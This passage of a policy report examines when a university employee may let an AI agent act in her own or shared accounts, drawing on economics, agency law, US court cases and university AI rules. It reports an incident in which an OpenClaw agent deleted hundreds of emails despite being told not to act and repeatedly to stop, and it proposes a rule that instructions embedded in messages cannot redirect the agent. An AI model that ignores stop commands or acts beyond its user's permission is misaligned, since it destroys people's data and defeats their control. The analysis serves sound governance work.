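- **Mode-specific:** the right concerns how she exercises a privilege, by hand or through software, and gives her no new privileges.

The last qualifier prevents users from invoking the right to get around security checks or demand a special technical interface. It also separates delegation from data portability, the ability to take one's data elsewhere. A service could let a user export all her messages and still forbid her to run an agent in her account.

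The paper then uses an economic model of a user, an agent provider and a platform to examine who should control this kind of access. Each invests before knowing how they will share the gains. The user sets up her workflows, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform pays for measures such as fraud detection. No contract can cover everything that might change later, so they have to bargain after investing. Each party's bargaining position depends on what it could get if the talks failed, and therefore on who can block the agent.

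Suppose, for example, that an agent creates 12 units of value if all three parties cooperate and none if any of them refuses. The model divides the gains by the *Shapley value*, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. Each party gets 4. Now suppose that the platform is not allowed to block the agent, and that the user and the provider could create 6 units without its cooperation. The platform's share falls to 2, and the other two get 5 each. If the user values the effort of setting up the agent at 4.5 units, she will do it only in the second case, even though 12 units of value were available in both.

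Economists call this problem *hold-up*. People invest too little because somebody else could later take much of the return. Zhang and Xu find that it lowers investment by users and agent providers when the platform has full control. Giving control to the user reduces hold-up, but the agent provider then spends too little on safety because it doesn't bear all the harm its product may do to the platform or to third parties.

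Zhang and Xu prefer *certified delegation*. If an agent meets verifiable standards, for example on authorisation, audit and data use, the platform can't refuse it access merely because software, and not the user, is operating the account. The platform can still exclude any other agent. In the paper's simulations, this arrangement loses less value than control by either side alone. But Zhang and Xu present the simulations as illustrations of the mechanism, not as estimates of the effects in any real dispute.

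The best arrangement also depends on the setting. User control looks better when most of the value comes from the user's own effort and the agent's ability, as in comparing products across a shop, while platform control does when identity, privacy or harm to others matters most. The paper's example of the latter is a messaging service such as WeChat, where an agent that summarises one person's conversations also processes what her friends wrote.

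The admissions mailbox resembles the messaging service. Applicants wrote the letters but gain little if the coordinator saves an hour. Hold-up is also less of a worry inside a university, because the university pays for the time she spends setting up the agent and benefits if she works faster, so it bears much of the loss if it blocks a useful agent. Although the model was built for commercial platforms, its reasoning gives the university a good case for keeping control or for approving particular agents on conditions.

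### The resource owner's case

The *Agentic AI Guidelines* of the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, require that the owner of any system an agent connects to (a "destination system") be able to set that system's rules for agents, including a complete ban.

The people who run a system have to protect the data in it. University policy, government rules or an agreement with whoever supplied the data may require them to keep AI agents out. The coordinator has probably never seen these agreements. She may know exactly what she wants her agent to do with student records but not know that the university has agreed not to let outside software process them. Wharton considers it unreasonable to expect a typical user, even a trained one, to work out which controls are appropriate across several systems.

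Wharton's guidelines require both the user's consent and the system owner's permission. They also forbid an agent from accessing anything that its user cannot.

The coordinator also cannot assume that the owner has consented just because the agent can get in. Wharton warns that destination systems cannot reliably detect agents, particularly those that work through a user's own browser. The head of admissions may therefore have let the agent in without knowing that it exists.

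Wharton's document expressly leaves out the benefits of agents, so it doesn't answer the worry that owners will refuse too readily. An office could ban every agent because nobody wants to think about the matter. Pattison and colleagues would make the owner justify the ban, whereas under Wharton's approach the agent stays out until the owner approves it.

For shared and official resources at work, Wharton's default seems better. The coordinator needs only one email to ask the head of admissions, while nobody can take back applicants' letters once an agent has sent them to the wrong place. The three tests from Pattison and colleagues are still a good way to judge the answer the coordinator gets. If the head of admissions is afraid that an agent will send out mistaken offers, she could let it read and sort messages but forbid it to send any. She would need a further reason to ban it entirely.

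### Can the coordinator appoint a substitute?

The law has long dealt with a similar problem among people. An *agent* is someone who acts on behalf of another, the *principal*. When the coordinator answers applicants, she is herself an agent and the university is her principal. Pattison and colleagues draw on this law for the duties of loyalty, care and obedience that an agent owes, and for the point at which she oversteps her authorisation.

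Agency law also limits what she can pass on. Under the rule *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate cannot delegate"), someone who holds a power for a principal's benefit may not let anyone else exercise discretion in using it unless the principal agrees. The principal chose her because he trusted her judgement, and a stranger's may be worse.

The rule is less strict than its Latin wording. The principal's agreement can be implicit, for instance because people in the agent's line of work always use assistants. An agent can also usually hand over mechanical tasks without asking. A collector who hires an art dealer to choose a painting expects the dealer to choose it personally, but would hardly mind if the dealer sent an assistant to fetch it.

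The rule doesn't strictly apply to software, which is not a person and can't be anybody's agent in the legal sense. The coordinator could say that she has appointed nobody and is using a tool, like a mail filter. This is a fair reply for some tasks, but it becomes less convincing as she hands over more of the judgement the university chose her for. The distinction between discretion and mechanical work is therefore still useful, even if a court would not apply it directly.

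When her agent sorts applications by the course code in the subject line, the task is mechanical. Deciding whether an applicant's excuse for missing the deadline is good enough requires discretion. Summaries are harder to classify. An agent that reduces a two-page letter to three lines makes no official decision, but if the summary leaves out the applicant's illness, the staff may never consider it.

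So her role does not let her appoint a substitute to judge applications. It may let her use software for mechanical work, if the university allows that software to process applicants' data. She needs that permission even for tasks that involve no discretion, because simple sorting can disclose every letter to an outside company. If she is unsure, the person to ask is the mailbox's owner, who in the French education ministry's system is also the only person who can add a human member.

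The colleague's calendar raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Even in a routine task like finding a free hour for a meeting, her agent might read private entries that he agreed to show only to her. She should ask him, and he may well let the agent see when he is busy but not why.

At the fictional university where she works, the coordinator would need the following consent in addition to her own. All of it is subject to the university's general rules, since a head of department can't permit what the university forbids.

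| Resource | Whose consent she also needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her own mailbox, calendar and unshared files | Nobody's for ordinary use, if the university permits the agent | The university leaves the daily handling to her |
| Shared files in her cloud folder | The co-editors', before the agent changes or deletes anything | They rely on the files |
| A colleague's calendar | The colleague's | He gave access to her, for one purpose |
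| Shared archive | The head of department's | It is the department's record |
| Group repository | The project leader's | The team works from it |
| Admissions mailbox | The head of admissions' | Messages there speak for the office |
| Student records | The registrar's | The university and its students depend on them |

### What US computer-access law decides

Courts have dealt with some of these questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or "exceeding authorized access".

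In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided what "exceeds authorised access" means. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, could search a database of licence plates for his work. He looked up a plate in exchange for money, which his department's rules forbade, and prosecutors charged him under the CFAA. The Court ruled in his favour. As Pattison and colleagues summarise the decision, a person exceeds authorised access by entering areas of a computer that she is not entitled to access. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so searching it for money didn't violate that part of the law.

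Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes the Court's approach as a "gates-up-or-down" analysis, in which the gate to a part of the system is either open to the user or closed. That is much closer to a test of what this report calls reach than of authority. Nobody concluded from the ruling that Van Buren had permission to sell the information. The Court also left open whether a contract or workplace policy can close a gate, or only a technical barrier can. If the coordinator let an agent into student records against the university's rules, *Van Buren* might help her against a federal hacking charge but would be of little use in a disciplinary hearing.

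*Amazon v. Perplexity* is about AI agents. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports the accusation that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and refused to stop when Amazon asked.

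In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. Pattison and colleagues, writing before the appeal was decided, saw a standard forming under which an agent would need authorisation from both the user and the platform. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect.

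According to a news story on Stockopedia, an investment site, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the appeal hearing that the user might be giving Perplexity the key, with Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy.

On 4 August 2026, the court rejected that picture. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains why the technical details mattered:

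1. The user gives the assistant a task in a browser on her own computer.
2. Her browser communicates with Amazon.
3. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on where to go next.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, and they called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The court therefore lifted the order against Perplexity.

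The court ruled in Perplexity's favour on who was accessing Amazon, without deciding that customers have a right to bring an agent. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, she also has to follow Amazon's rules. In his comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, and whether Amazon could bring claims against them instead.

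On 10 September, the appeals court refused a further request from Amazon and left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint. It now alleges that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what Perplexity told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In the latest ruling, on 1 December, a judge cut back the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has yet issued a final judgment on the whole case.

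### Why these rulings don't settle matters inside an employer

Even a final victory for Perplexity would leave most of the coordinator's questions unanswered. The Ninth Circuit expressly limited its holding to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA, based on the evidence about this one assistant on Amazon's site. It did not decide other claims against Perplexity, and other appeals courts don't have to follow its ruling.

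The coordinator's position also differs from that of an Amazon shopper, who has a contract with Amazon and buys things for herself. The university gives the coordinator access for her job, and it can tell her how to do that job, including which software to use. If it forbids agents in the admissions mailbox, it can rely on its own rules and its duties to the students and applicants whose data it keeps, without having to show that she committed a computer crime.

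*Van Buren* did involve a workplace system, but the Court was deciding whether an employee had committed a federal crime, and an employer can forbid many things that aren't crimes. The university's policy and the head of admissions are therefore better guides than either case to whether an agent may use the admissions mailbox. The law may differ outside the United States, where data protection and employment law can give additional rights to both the employee and the people in her files.

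### Responsibility is not authority

Many institutions tell staff that they are responsible for whatever their agents do. This responsibility does not by itself entitle staff to decide where to use an agent, because someone can be responsible for an act that she had no authority to carry out.

Wharton bases its assumption that users are accountable partly on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. It also allows contracts to be formed by "electronic agents", programs that can act without anyone reviewing each step. If a business sets up a program to order paper whenever stocks run low, it normally can't disown an order just because no employee saw it.

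The sentence that Wharton quotes as coming from UETA has the wording of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. It provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person concerned, but it gives no test for attribution. Both laws are about transactions, so they are of little use in deciding who answers for an agent that deletes 500 files from a departmental archive. An employer can settle that in its own rules.

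Suppose the coordinator's agent writes from the admissions address and offers an applicant a place. The university may have to honour the offer because the applicant had good reason to trust the address, and it may then hold the coordinator responsible for the mistake. But neither outcome means that the head of admissions had allowed the agent to make offers. Authority has to exist before the agent acts, and attributing the act to someone afterwards does not create it. Otherwise, anyone willing to take the blame could let an agent act in any system she could open.

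Wharton's rules make users accountable for their agents but also let systems ban agents altogether, so a user who ignores a ban is accountable for an agent she was not allowed to use. The coordinator's login in the mailbox's records would help the university trace the offer to her, but it would not show that her agent was allowed to use the mailbox. For that she would need other evidence, such as the email in which the head of admissions agreed to it.

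## Writing the rule: how institutions draw the boundary

If the coordinator had to write to every resource owner each time she thought of a new task for her agent, she would soon stop asking or stop using the agent. A written rule answers the routine questions in advance. Several universities published rules or advice on AI agents in 2026, and they disagree about what should determine where an agent may act. Some go by the system the agent connects to or by how sensitive the data is, while others rely on the user's judgement or exclude particular products. A binding decision and a professor's own advice can look much alike on a university website, so it is important to check whether each text is binding.

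### Deciding by system and owner

The University of Georgia's *UGA Guidance on Acceptable Use of AI* (2025) distinguishes permission to access the university's data from permission to use it in an AI model. An employee who wants to use data in a new way must seek permission, starting with her supervisor. Each unit also designates data stewards, who know a particular field of data well, such as student records, and approve requests for access to it. A steward is in effect the resource owner for that data. If the guidance conflicts with the university's AI policy, the policy prevails.

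The procedure for connecting an AI tool to another system is in the University of Georgia's *Integration Request Guidelines for AI Tools*, from June 2026. They apply to four chat services that the university supports: ChatGPT Edu, Claude Enterprise for Education, Gemini AI Pro for Education and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Who has to agree depends on the system at the other end:

- **A service that the user signs in to with a non-university account**, such as a private Gmail account: the university allows the connection if it exposes no university data.
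- **The university's Microsoft or Google tenant**, meaning its own section of the provider's cloud: the security office's Red Team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, must test the connection and sign it off.
- **Enterprise systems**, such as the student information system Banner, and systems directly connected to them: leadership and governance committees must approve, and so must the data stewards.
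- **Other systems that hold student data under a data protection contract**, such as the video service Kaltura: the university checks the protections in the contract, and the data stewards must approve.
- **Anything else that involves no sensitive or restricted data:** the system's owner decides.

At Georgia, the coordinator would need approval from the committees and the stewards before her agent could access student records. Her own mailbox, the admissions mailbox and her colleague's calendar would probably all be in the same tenant, so the same Red Team test would apply to each. The test can show whether a connection is secure, but the coordinator would still have to ask the head of admissions whether she wants an agent reading applicants' letters.

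The categories also overlap. One of Georgia's examples for the last category is linking the scheduling service Calendly to a university mail account, and that account presumably belongs to one of the two tenants as well. It is unclear whether "the system's owner" for a mail account is the person who uses it or the office that runs the mail service.

The guidelines don't cover custom-built models, ordinary commercial subscriptions to the same four services, or agents installed on university systems. This omission doesn't give employees permission to use them. For sensitive or restricted data, the wider guidance allows only tools that the university has vetted and bought, or free and open-source models that run entirely on a local machine with no cloud connection.

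In Canada, the University of Ottawa's *Guidelines for acceptable use of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot chat* (2026) require anyone who builds a Copilot agent to make sure that it uses only information they are authorised to access, and that this access is "appropriate for the intended use". A permission setting can check the first condition but not the second. Before sharing an agent that draws on a restricted source, the builder must confirm with the data owner that sharing is allowed. Staff may not use other generative AI tools with university information unless the university has specifically approved them.

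### Deciding by the data and the kind of agent

Wharton starts with the sensitivity of the data. Penn classifies data as low, moderate or high risk, and Wharton treats moderate-risk personal information and student records (covered by FERPA, the US student privacy law) as a separate category. Wharton then distinguishes agents by the account they run on, because a contract may protect the university's data when a product is used on one account but not on another.

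| Account the agent runs on | Low risk | Moderate risk | Moderate-risk personal data and student records | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial account | Yes | No | No | No |
| Account with contractual protection | Yes | Yes | No, with a reservation | No |
| Protected account that keeps no data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The reservation is about requests to have personal data erased. If the university deletes a student record from its system but an agent has kept the conversation in which it read that record, a copy survives. Wharton would drop the prohibition for protected accounts if it turned out that Penn doesn't need to erase people's data before the agent's copies expire.

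This kind of rule can draw a different boundary from one that separates personal from shared resources. The coordinator's mailbox contains newsletters, but also the letter from the student who missed an exam because he was ill. If an agent can read the whole mailbox, it makes sense to base which agents she may use on the most sensitive message in it. The University of Ottawa applies the same reasoning to Copilot's output, which users must treat according to the most sensitive information in it. They must also consider whether several harmless facts could reveal something confidential when combined. So a data rule might allow an ordinary protected agent into the group repository, which isn't the coordinator's, but not into her own mailbox.

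The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* forbids users from processing any personal data with agentic tools. Read literally, this rule would bar agents from almost every mailbox, because most emails include the sender's name and address. The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026) also ties its advice to the classification of the data, and lists permitted and unauthorised uses.

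Wharton's other proposal is about how an agent gets access. An agent can operate a website through the user's browser after she has logged in, so its activity looks like an ordinary visit from her. Or it can connect through an interface that the system's owner has built for agents, typically using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to offer its data and functions to AI software. Such an interface lets the owner offer only some functions and log agents' actions separately.

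Wharton has drafted a policy that would let people use agents only through mechanisms meant and documented for that purpose. It would forbid giving an agent a login session with a PennKey, Penn's university-wide username. Anyone caught breaking it would, at a minimum, lose access to the system concerned until the problem was fixed. The policy is not in force, but Wharton thinks the whole university should adopt it.

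The ban would help Wharton hold users accountable, which is difficult if nobody can tell an agent's actions from the user's. But agents are hard to detect, which is a reason for the ban and also makes it hard to enforce. Wharton admits that students generally use their own computers, and that systems such as Canvas, where they find course materials, will probably have to allow access from those computers despite the risk.

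### Deciding by the user's judgement

The University of Vermont leaves much of the decision to users. It tells them to treat an agent's actions as their own and not to let it do anything they would not be authorised to do themselves. The questions on a checklist for users include whether the agent really needs this level of access and what could go wrong if it misunderstands the task. The university's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* adds that users should not grant broad or persistent access, or leave the agent unsupervised when it handles sensitive data, money or changes to systems. Both pages are early-release guidance, last updated on 31 August 2026, and the university warns that they may change.

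Such advice can cover newly released products, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. The coordinator may delete a message from the admissions mailbox by hand, so an agent that deleted it for her would be doing only what she may do herself, even though nobody has agreed that she may delegate the job. UVM makes her responsible for checking that each action is "appropriate and authorized". A careful user would therefore ask the mailbox's owner, but a less careful one could read the same page and conclude that her own access was enough.

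The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, an advisory last updated in June 2026, also expects users to watch their agents, but it sets firmer limits. Users should avoid connecting an agent to an account with broad access to restricted or confidential data, and they should not let one control an active session in a critical system, such as one for clinical work, personnel, finance or research. Any unit that wants to automate an official function, including admissions, should first go through a documented review.

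Under the limit on accounts, the coordinator should probably not connect an agent to her login even to sort her newsletters, because the login also opens 30,000 student records. A colleague with an identical mailbox but no access to the records could connect one. This is unfair to the coordinator in a sense, but it is sensible if the agent would inherit her whole account. If the university could confine the agent to her mailbox, it would have much less reason to treat the two differently.

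The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* page belongs in this group more for its title than its content. It is meant to set out "User Responsibilities", but it mostly describes the security office's work. The office's vendor risk team must review any use that gives a vendor access to university data, and review it again if the use changes significantly. The team must also review the vendor's system when the product changes, particularly when the model has a new version.

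The University of Minnesota worries that an agent can link to new data sources and suddenly expand the data it handles. If the coordinator's agent had approval to sort her mail and she now wanted it to compare the senders with student records, she would be putting the same product to a new use. The security office can review that use only if someone reports it, so in practice reporting it becomes one of the user's responsibilities after all.

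### Keeping the agent out

Polk Wagner, a professor at Penn's law school, tells colleagues that they currently cannot connect Claude, ChatGPT or any other external agent to the school's Microsoft 365 service, which includes their email, calendars, OneDrive and Teams. He calls his page "working guidelines, not university policy", so it describes the restriction but isn't the source of it.

Wagner suggests that colleagues give the agent a dedicated working folder, with a subfolder for each project, and put in it only what they are willing to let the agent read. Because the folder starts empty, the user doesn't have to remember everything that needs excluding. If the coordinator wanted to compare quotations from 20 suppliers, she could copy them into such a folder, and the agent could damage only the copies. This doesn't help with sorting an inbox, because the messages have to be sorted where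 they are.

Other institutions exclude a specific product. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and can read files, send emails and carry out system commands. In a notice on its *Cybersecurity* page, Colorado State University tells students, faculty and staff that they are "advised to not use" it on university devices or accounts. Claw Times, a news site about such tools, called the advisory a ban. It reported that the university told people who had already connected OpenClaw to revoke its permissions and check their sent mail, cloud storage and calendar for unexpected actions, and that researchers could apply for an exception. The university's notice is the better guide to whether OpenClaw is banned or only discouraged, which matters for an employee who uses it anyway.

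Since 7 May 2026, the University of Helsinki (2026) has banned OpenClaw and similar personal agent platforms on the devices it manages centrally. The ban covers similar platforms because an open-source project can return under a new name. The university had already found OpenClaw on some of its machines, but had no reports of damage. A dean can permit AI research with OpenClaw, but only in an isolated environment, on accounts created for the purpose with limited rights, and with entirely open or synthetic data.

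These exclusions cover different things, which leaves gaps. Colorado State's advice covers devices and accounts. Helsinki's ban applies to managed devices, so its wording doesn't cover an agent that runs on an employee's own laptop and signs in to her university mailbox, although other rules might. The Chinese University of Hong Kong tells users not to install OpenClaw on machines connected to the campus network. Outside universities, CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* bans OpenClaw and related tools from the company's devices and from any environment the company manages.

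Governments have so far been less absolute. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* acknowledges that such agents make people more productive and refers readers to a case study on deploying them responsibly. TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks* reports that China's national computer emergency centre told users to review the software's permissions and disable unnecessary public access. At the same time, several local governments were encouraging its use, some with subsidies.

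The University of Birmingham in England has chosen a middle course between exclusion and general access. Its IT innovation team builds connections that are read-only by default. Projects need approval for write access, based on the purpose, the risk and the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage from a mistake could spread. The team asks why anyone would give an agent a connection that they wouldn't give an uninformed intern. A read-only agent can't empty the shared archive, but it can disclose what it finds there, so the rule still needs to specify which places the agent may read.

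### What each rule would mean for the coordinator's own mailbox

Suppose the coordinator worked at each of these universities in turn and asked only whether she could connect an agent to her own mailbox. The answers below follow from the published wording, and a real office might decide otherwise.

| Institution | What the boundary mainly depends on | Her own mailbox | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Georgia | System and its owner | After a Red Team test, for the four supported services | Guidelines for deciding requests |
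| University of Ottawa | Approved tool, purpose and data owner | With Copilot, for authorised purposes | University guideline |
| Wharton | Data class and kind of account | Depends on the most sensitive mail, and never through her login session | Recommendations and proposed policy |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | Personal data and campus network | Practically never | Instruction to users |
| UVM | User's judgement | With an approved tool and no more access than the task needs | Early-release guidance |
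| University of Kansas | User's judgement, with limits by account and system | Probably not, because the same login opens student records | Advisory |
| University of Minnesota | Vendor, use and product version | After a security review | Description of a required review |
| Stanford | Access the agent inherits | Preferably through a separate account | Guidance |
| Wagner, for Penn Law | Whether the agent is external | No, for now | Unofficial guidelines reporting a restriction |
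| Colorado State University | Product | Not with OpenClaw | Advisory |
| University of Helsinki | Product and device | Not with OpenClaw or similar on a managed device | Binding ban |
| University of Birmingham | Reading or writing | Reading first, and writing after approval | IT team's stated practice |

### Should an agent start in the user's own mailbox?

None of these rules defines the area where an agent may work as a person's own mailbox, calendar and cloud folder. The closest rule covers apps in general. The University of Connecticut's *Microsoft 365 App Permissions* lists accessing mailboxes as the signed-in user among the permissions an app may request without an IT administrator's approval. But a signed-in user may be able to open several mailboxes, and the permission as described isn't limited to her own.

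Illinois State University's *Microsoft 365 3rd Party App Consent Requests* treats shared resources as a special concern. The university objects to one app, which connects Zoom's chat service to OneDrive and SharePoint, because the app needs "risky levels of access to shared Microsoft 365 resources".

There is a good case for a rule that starts the agent in the user's personal digital space. She knows what is there and can usually tell whether the agent has done its job properly. She suffers most of the harm if it deletes something, and she doesn't need another owner's consent for ordinary use. The rule is also short enough to remember. Its weakness is that a mailbox is not particularly safe. Strangers can send instructions to it, it holds other people's confidences, and it often receives password-reset links for her other accounts.

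Stanford advises against connecting agents directly to "personal/admin accounts" and prefers separate service accounts where feasible. Its concern is inherited permissions rather than agents reading mail, since the same page recommends giving them limited mailboxes and selected folders. An agent that signs in as the coordinator can access 120,000 items, and somebody then has to remove its access to the 103,000 outside her personal space. If the agent has its own account, it has no access at first, and she can add her mailbox.

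Giving an agent its own account creates a different risk. Microsoft explains that such an agent can open only what people share with it, but that, without safeguards, anyone who can interact with it may get answers based on everything it can see. If the coordinator shared her mailbox with an agent that her colleague could also question, he might learn about the student's illness from it. The agent should therefore respond only to her, or have access only to information that everyone who uses it may know.

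Georgia has yet another reason for reviewing connections even to one person's account. Its decisions depend on whether a service needs data protections and whether a contract guarantees them, which the coordinator can't learn from a consent screen. *Help Keep UWSP Data Safe When Connecting Third-Party Applications*, from UW-Stevens Point, a University of Wisconsin campus, gives a further reason for central review. An app with permission may be able to keep reading the approved data without ever knowing the user's password. However, review takes time, and staff who have to wait may be tempted to use something nobody has checked.

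Some of the disagreement comes from the word "personal". In Georgia's guidelines, a personal account is one from outside the university, so the coordinator's work mailbox isn't personal. Stanford doesn't define the word, but its warning about inherited permissions suggests Stanford means an individual's own login. A rule that says "personal accounts only" could therefore limit one employee's agent to her private Gmail and another's to her work mail.

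The three positions are mostly compatible because they concern different things. The personal-space rule determines which resources the agent may use, Stanford's advice concerns which account it uses to reach them, and Georgia's review concerns whether the connection is safe. A university could approve a product, give the agent its own account, and let the coordinator share only her own mailbox with it. The positions conflict where separate accounts aren't available. If the coordinator must either give the agent her full login or wait, she should wait, or use a folder of copies as Wagner suggests, because the full login includes student records. For an employee whose login gives access to little beyond her own mail, it seems reasonable to start with that login and a product the university has approved.

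### A model rule for the coordinator

Some products can't strictly enforce such a limit. The University at Buffalo's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Premium* page says that users cannot entirely block Copilot's access to their content but can influence it with a prompt such as "only consider my email". In that case, the rule is only a request to the agent, so the university might refuse to approve the product for an account as powerful as the coordinator's.

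The following rule is invented, like the coordinator's university. It assumes that the university has approved an agent for her and has a separate list of actions that need someone's approval.

1. *This rule applies to the agent named in the approval, running on the account that the university provides for it.*

Otherwise, "an approved agent" could include the same product on a subscription the coordinator pays for herself, under which the university may have no contract to protect its data.

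2. *The agent may work in the mailbox, calendar and cloud folder that the university assigned to the coordinator for her own use.*

This replaces the less precise "my email". Anthropic says users of its Microsoft 365 connector can search shared mailboxes they have delegate access to, although the connector can only read them. A search of "my email" could therefore include letters from applicants. The clause also makes clear that "personal" does not mean her private accounts.

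3. *The agent may not open anything else, even if the coordinator can. The admissions mailbox, her colleague's calendar, the shared archive, the group repository and student records are all outside the permitted area.*

The first sentence prevents anyone from treating access as permission, and it covers resources she gains later. The list isn't strictly necessary, but it saves the agent from working out that a folder under her name belongs to the admissions office.

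4. *Files that other people can open, and meetings with guests or a booked room, count as shared. The agent may read them but may not change, move or delete them. If it cannot tell whether an item is shared, it treats the item as shared and asks the coordinator.*

Without this clause, "her folder" would include the 240 files she shares with colleagues. The agent will sometimes ask about a file that nobody else has opened for years, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with deleting a file somebody needs.

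5. *Elsewhere in the permitted area, the agent may read, label and sort items and prepare drafts. It may send, share or delete something only as the list of approvals allows.*

"Work in" might mean anything from looking to deleting. When the coordinator types, "Clear out the old things I don't need", the agent can label likely candidates, but the request alone doesn't authorize it to delete them.

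6. *The agent may use what it reads only for the task the coordinator gave it. It may not pass the contents to a person or service that the task and the university's rules do not cover.*

People easily mistake permission to read for permission to disclose. The agent may read the student's letter to find the date of his exam, but it may not mention his illness in a summary for the whole department or send the letter to an outside translation service.

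7. *Only the coordinator may give the agent instructions. Nothing written in a message, file or invitation can change this rule.*

A message saying "please update the archive" might be a genuine request from the head of department or a stranger's attempt to take over the agent. Either way, it is addressed to the coordinator, and she decides what to do about it. This clause settles who has the right to instruct the agent, but it can't guarantee that the agent obeys nobody else, because a model may still follow instructions in the text it reads.

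8. *The owner of another resource may add it to the permitted area in writing, naming the resource, the task, the permitted actions and an end date. The university's general restrictions still apply.*

If the head of admissions replies "Fine by me" to an email about the agent, the coordinator can't tell whether the agent may only read new applications or also answer them, or how long the permission lasts. An adequate reply would be: "Until 31 January 2027, your agent may read new messages in the admissions mailbox and list them by course. It may not send, move or delete any."

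9. *This permission ends on 31 January 2027. It ends earlier if the coordinator changes jobs, or if the product gains functions that the university has not reviewed.*

An approval with no end date could outlast the reasons for it. If a coordinator moved to the finance office and kept the same login, the agent would still be approved to act on her account, including anything her new post let her access.

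## Setting which actions need approval, and whose

The model rule limits the coordinator's agent to her own mailbox, calendar and folder. She also needs a separate list of approvals for sending, sharing and deleting, because an agent can do a great deal of damage within its user's own mailbox.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), show that she added "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent started deleting messages anyway. In her screenshots, she asks it at 6:00 p.m. what is going on, then tells it to stop three times over the next three minutes. It keeps issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to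 the computer hosting it. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, she lost hundreds of emails.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where its good performance earned her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that this happens in long sessions, when the text reaches the limit of what a model can work with at one time and the software compresses it to continue. Yue believes her instruction was lost in the compression, but that doesn't explain why the agent also carried on after her later messages telling it to stop.

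A rule about where the agent may act would not have helped Yue, because the mailbox was her own and she had given the agent access. Her only protection was an instruction in the conversation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) concludes from the case that such an instruction is not necessarily enforced, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that when Yue confronted the agent, it admitted the violation and promised that it wouldn't happen again. But that promise is also just text in a conversation, and the next compaction could remove it. A requirement to ask first is reliable only if it is part of the software that carries out the deletion.

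### Impact and reversibility

An agent that asked before every step would be safer than Yue's and almost useless. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal departments, shows how much room there is between the extremes. It describes four ways to schedule a meeting:

1. **Assistive:** the software suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations.
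2. **Semi-autonomous:** the system proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval.
3. **High autonomy:** the system schedules the meeting from a general instruction, such as to find a time with three named colleagues next week. It logs what it did and notifies the user.
4. **Adaptive autonomy:** the system watches for changes in people's availability and proposes or carries out a new time within set limits. It refers exceptions to a person.

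The last three levels could all use the same permissions on the coordinator's calendar, but they differ in when she gets to decide. At the second level, she sees the invitation before her guests do, and at the third, she learns about it afterwards. At the fourth, her agent could move the weekly seminar and lose its room while she is at lunch.

The Government of Canada advises departments to make agents read-only by default where possible, and it counts both viewing and drafting as read-only. Departments should let an agent edit, send or publish only when a task needs it, and only for that step. A person should confirm any action that changes the state of a system before the agent takes it, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible.

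An action can go ahead without confirmation only if it has little impact and is easy to reverse. Labelling a newsletter qualifies, because it affects nobody and the coordinator can remove the label in a second. A thank-you note has little impact but can't be recalled, and marking a student as withdrawn is easy to reverse on the screen but has a high impact, so both need confirmation. The word "demonstrably" leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to skip the confirmation.

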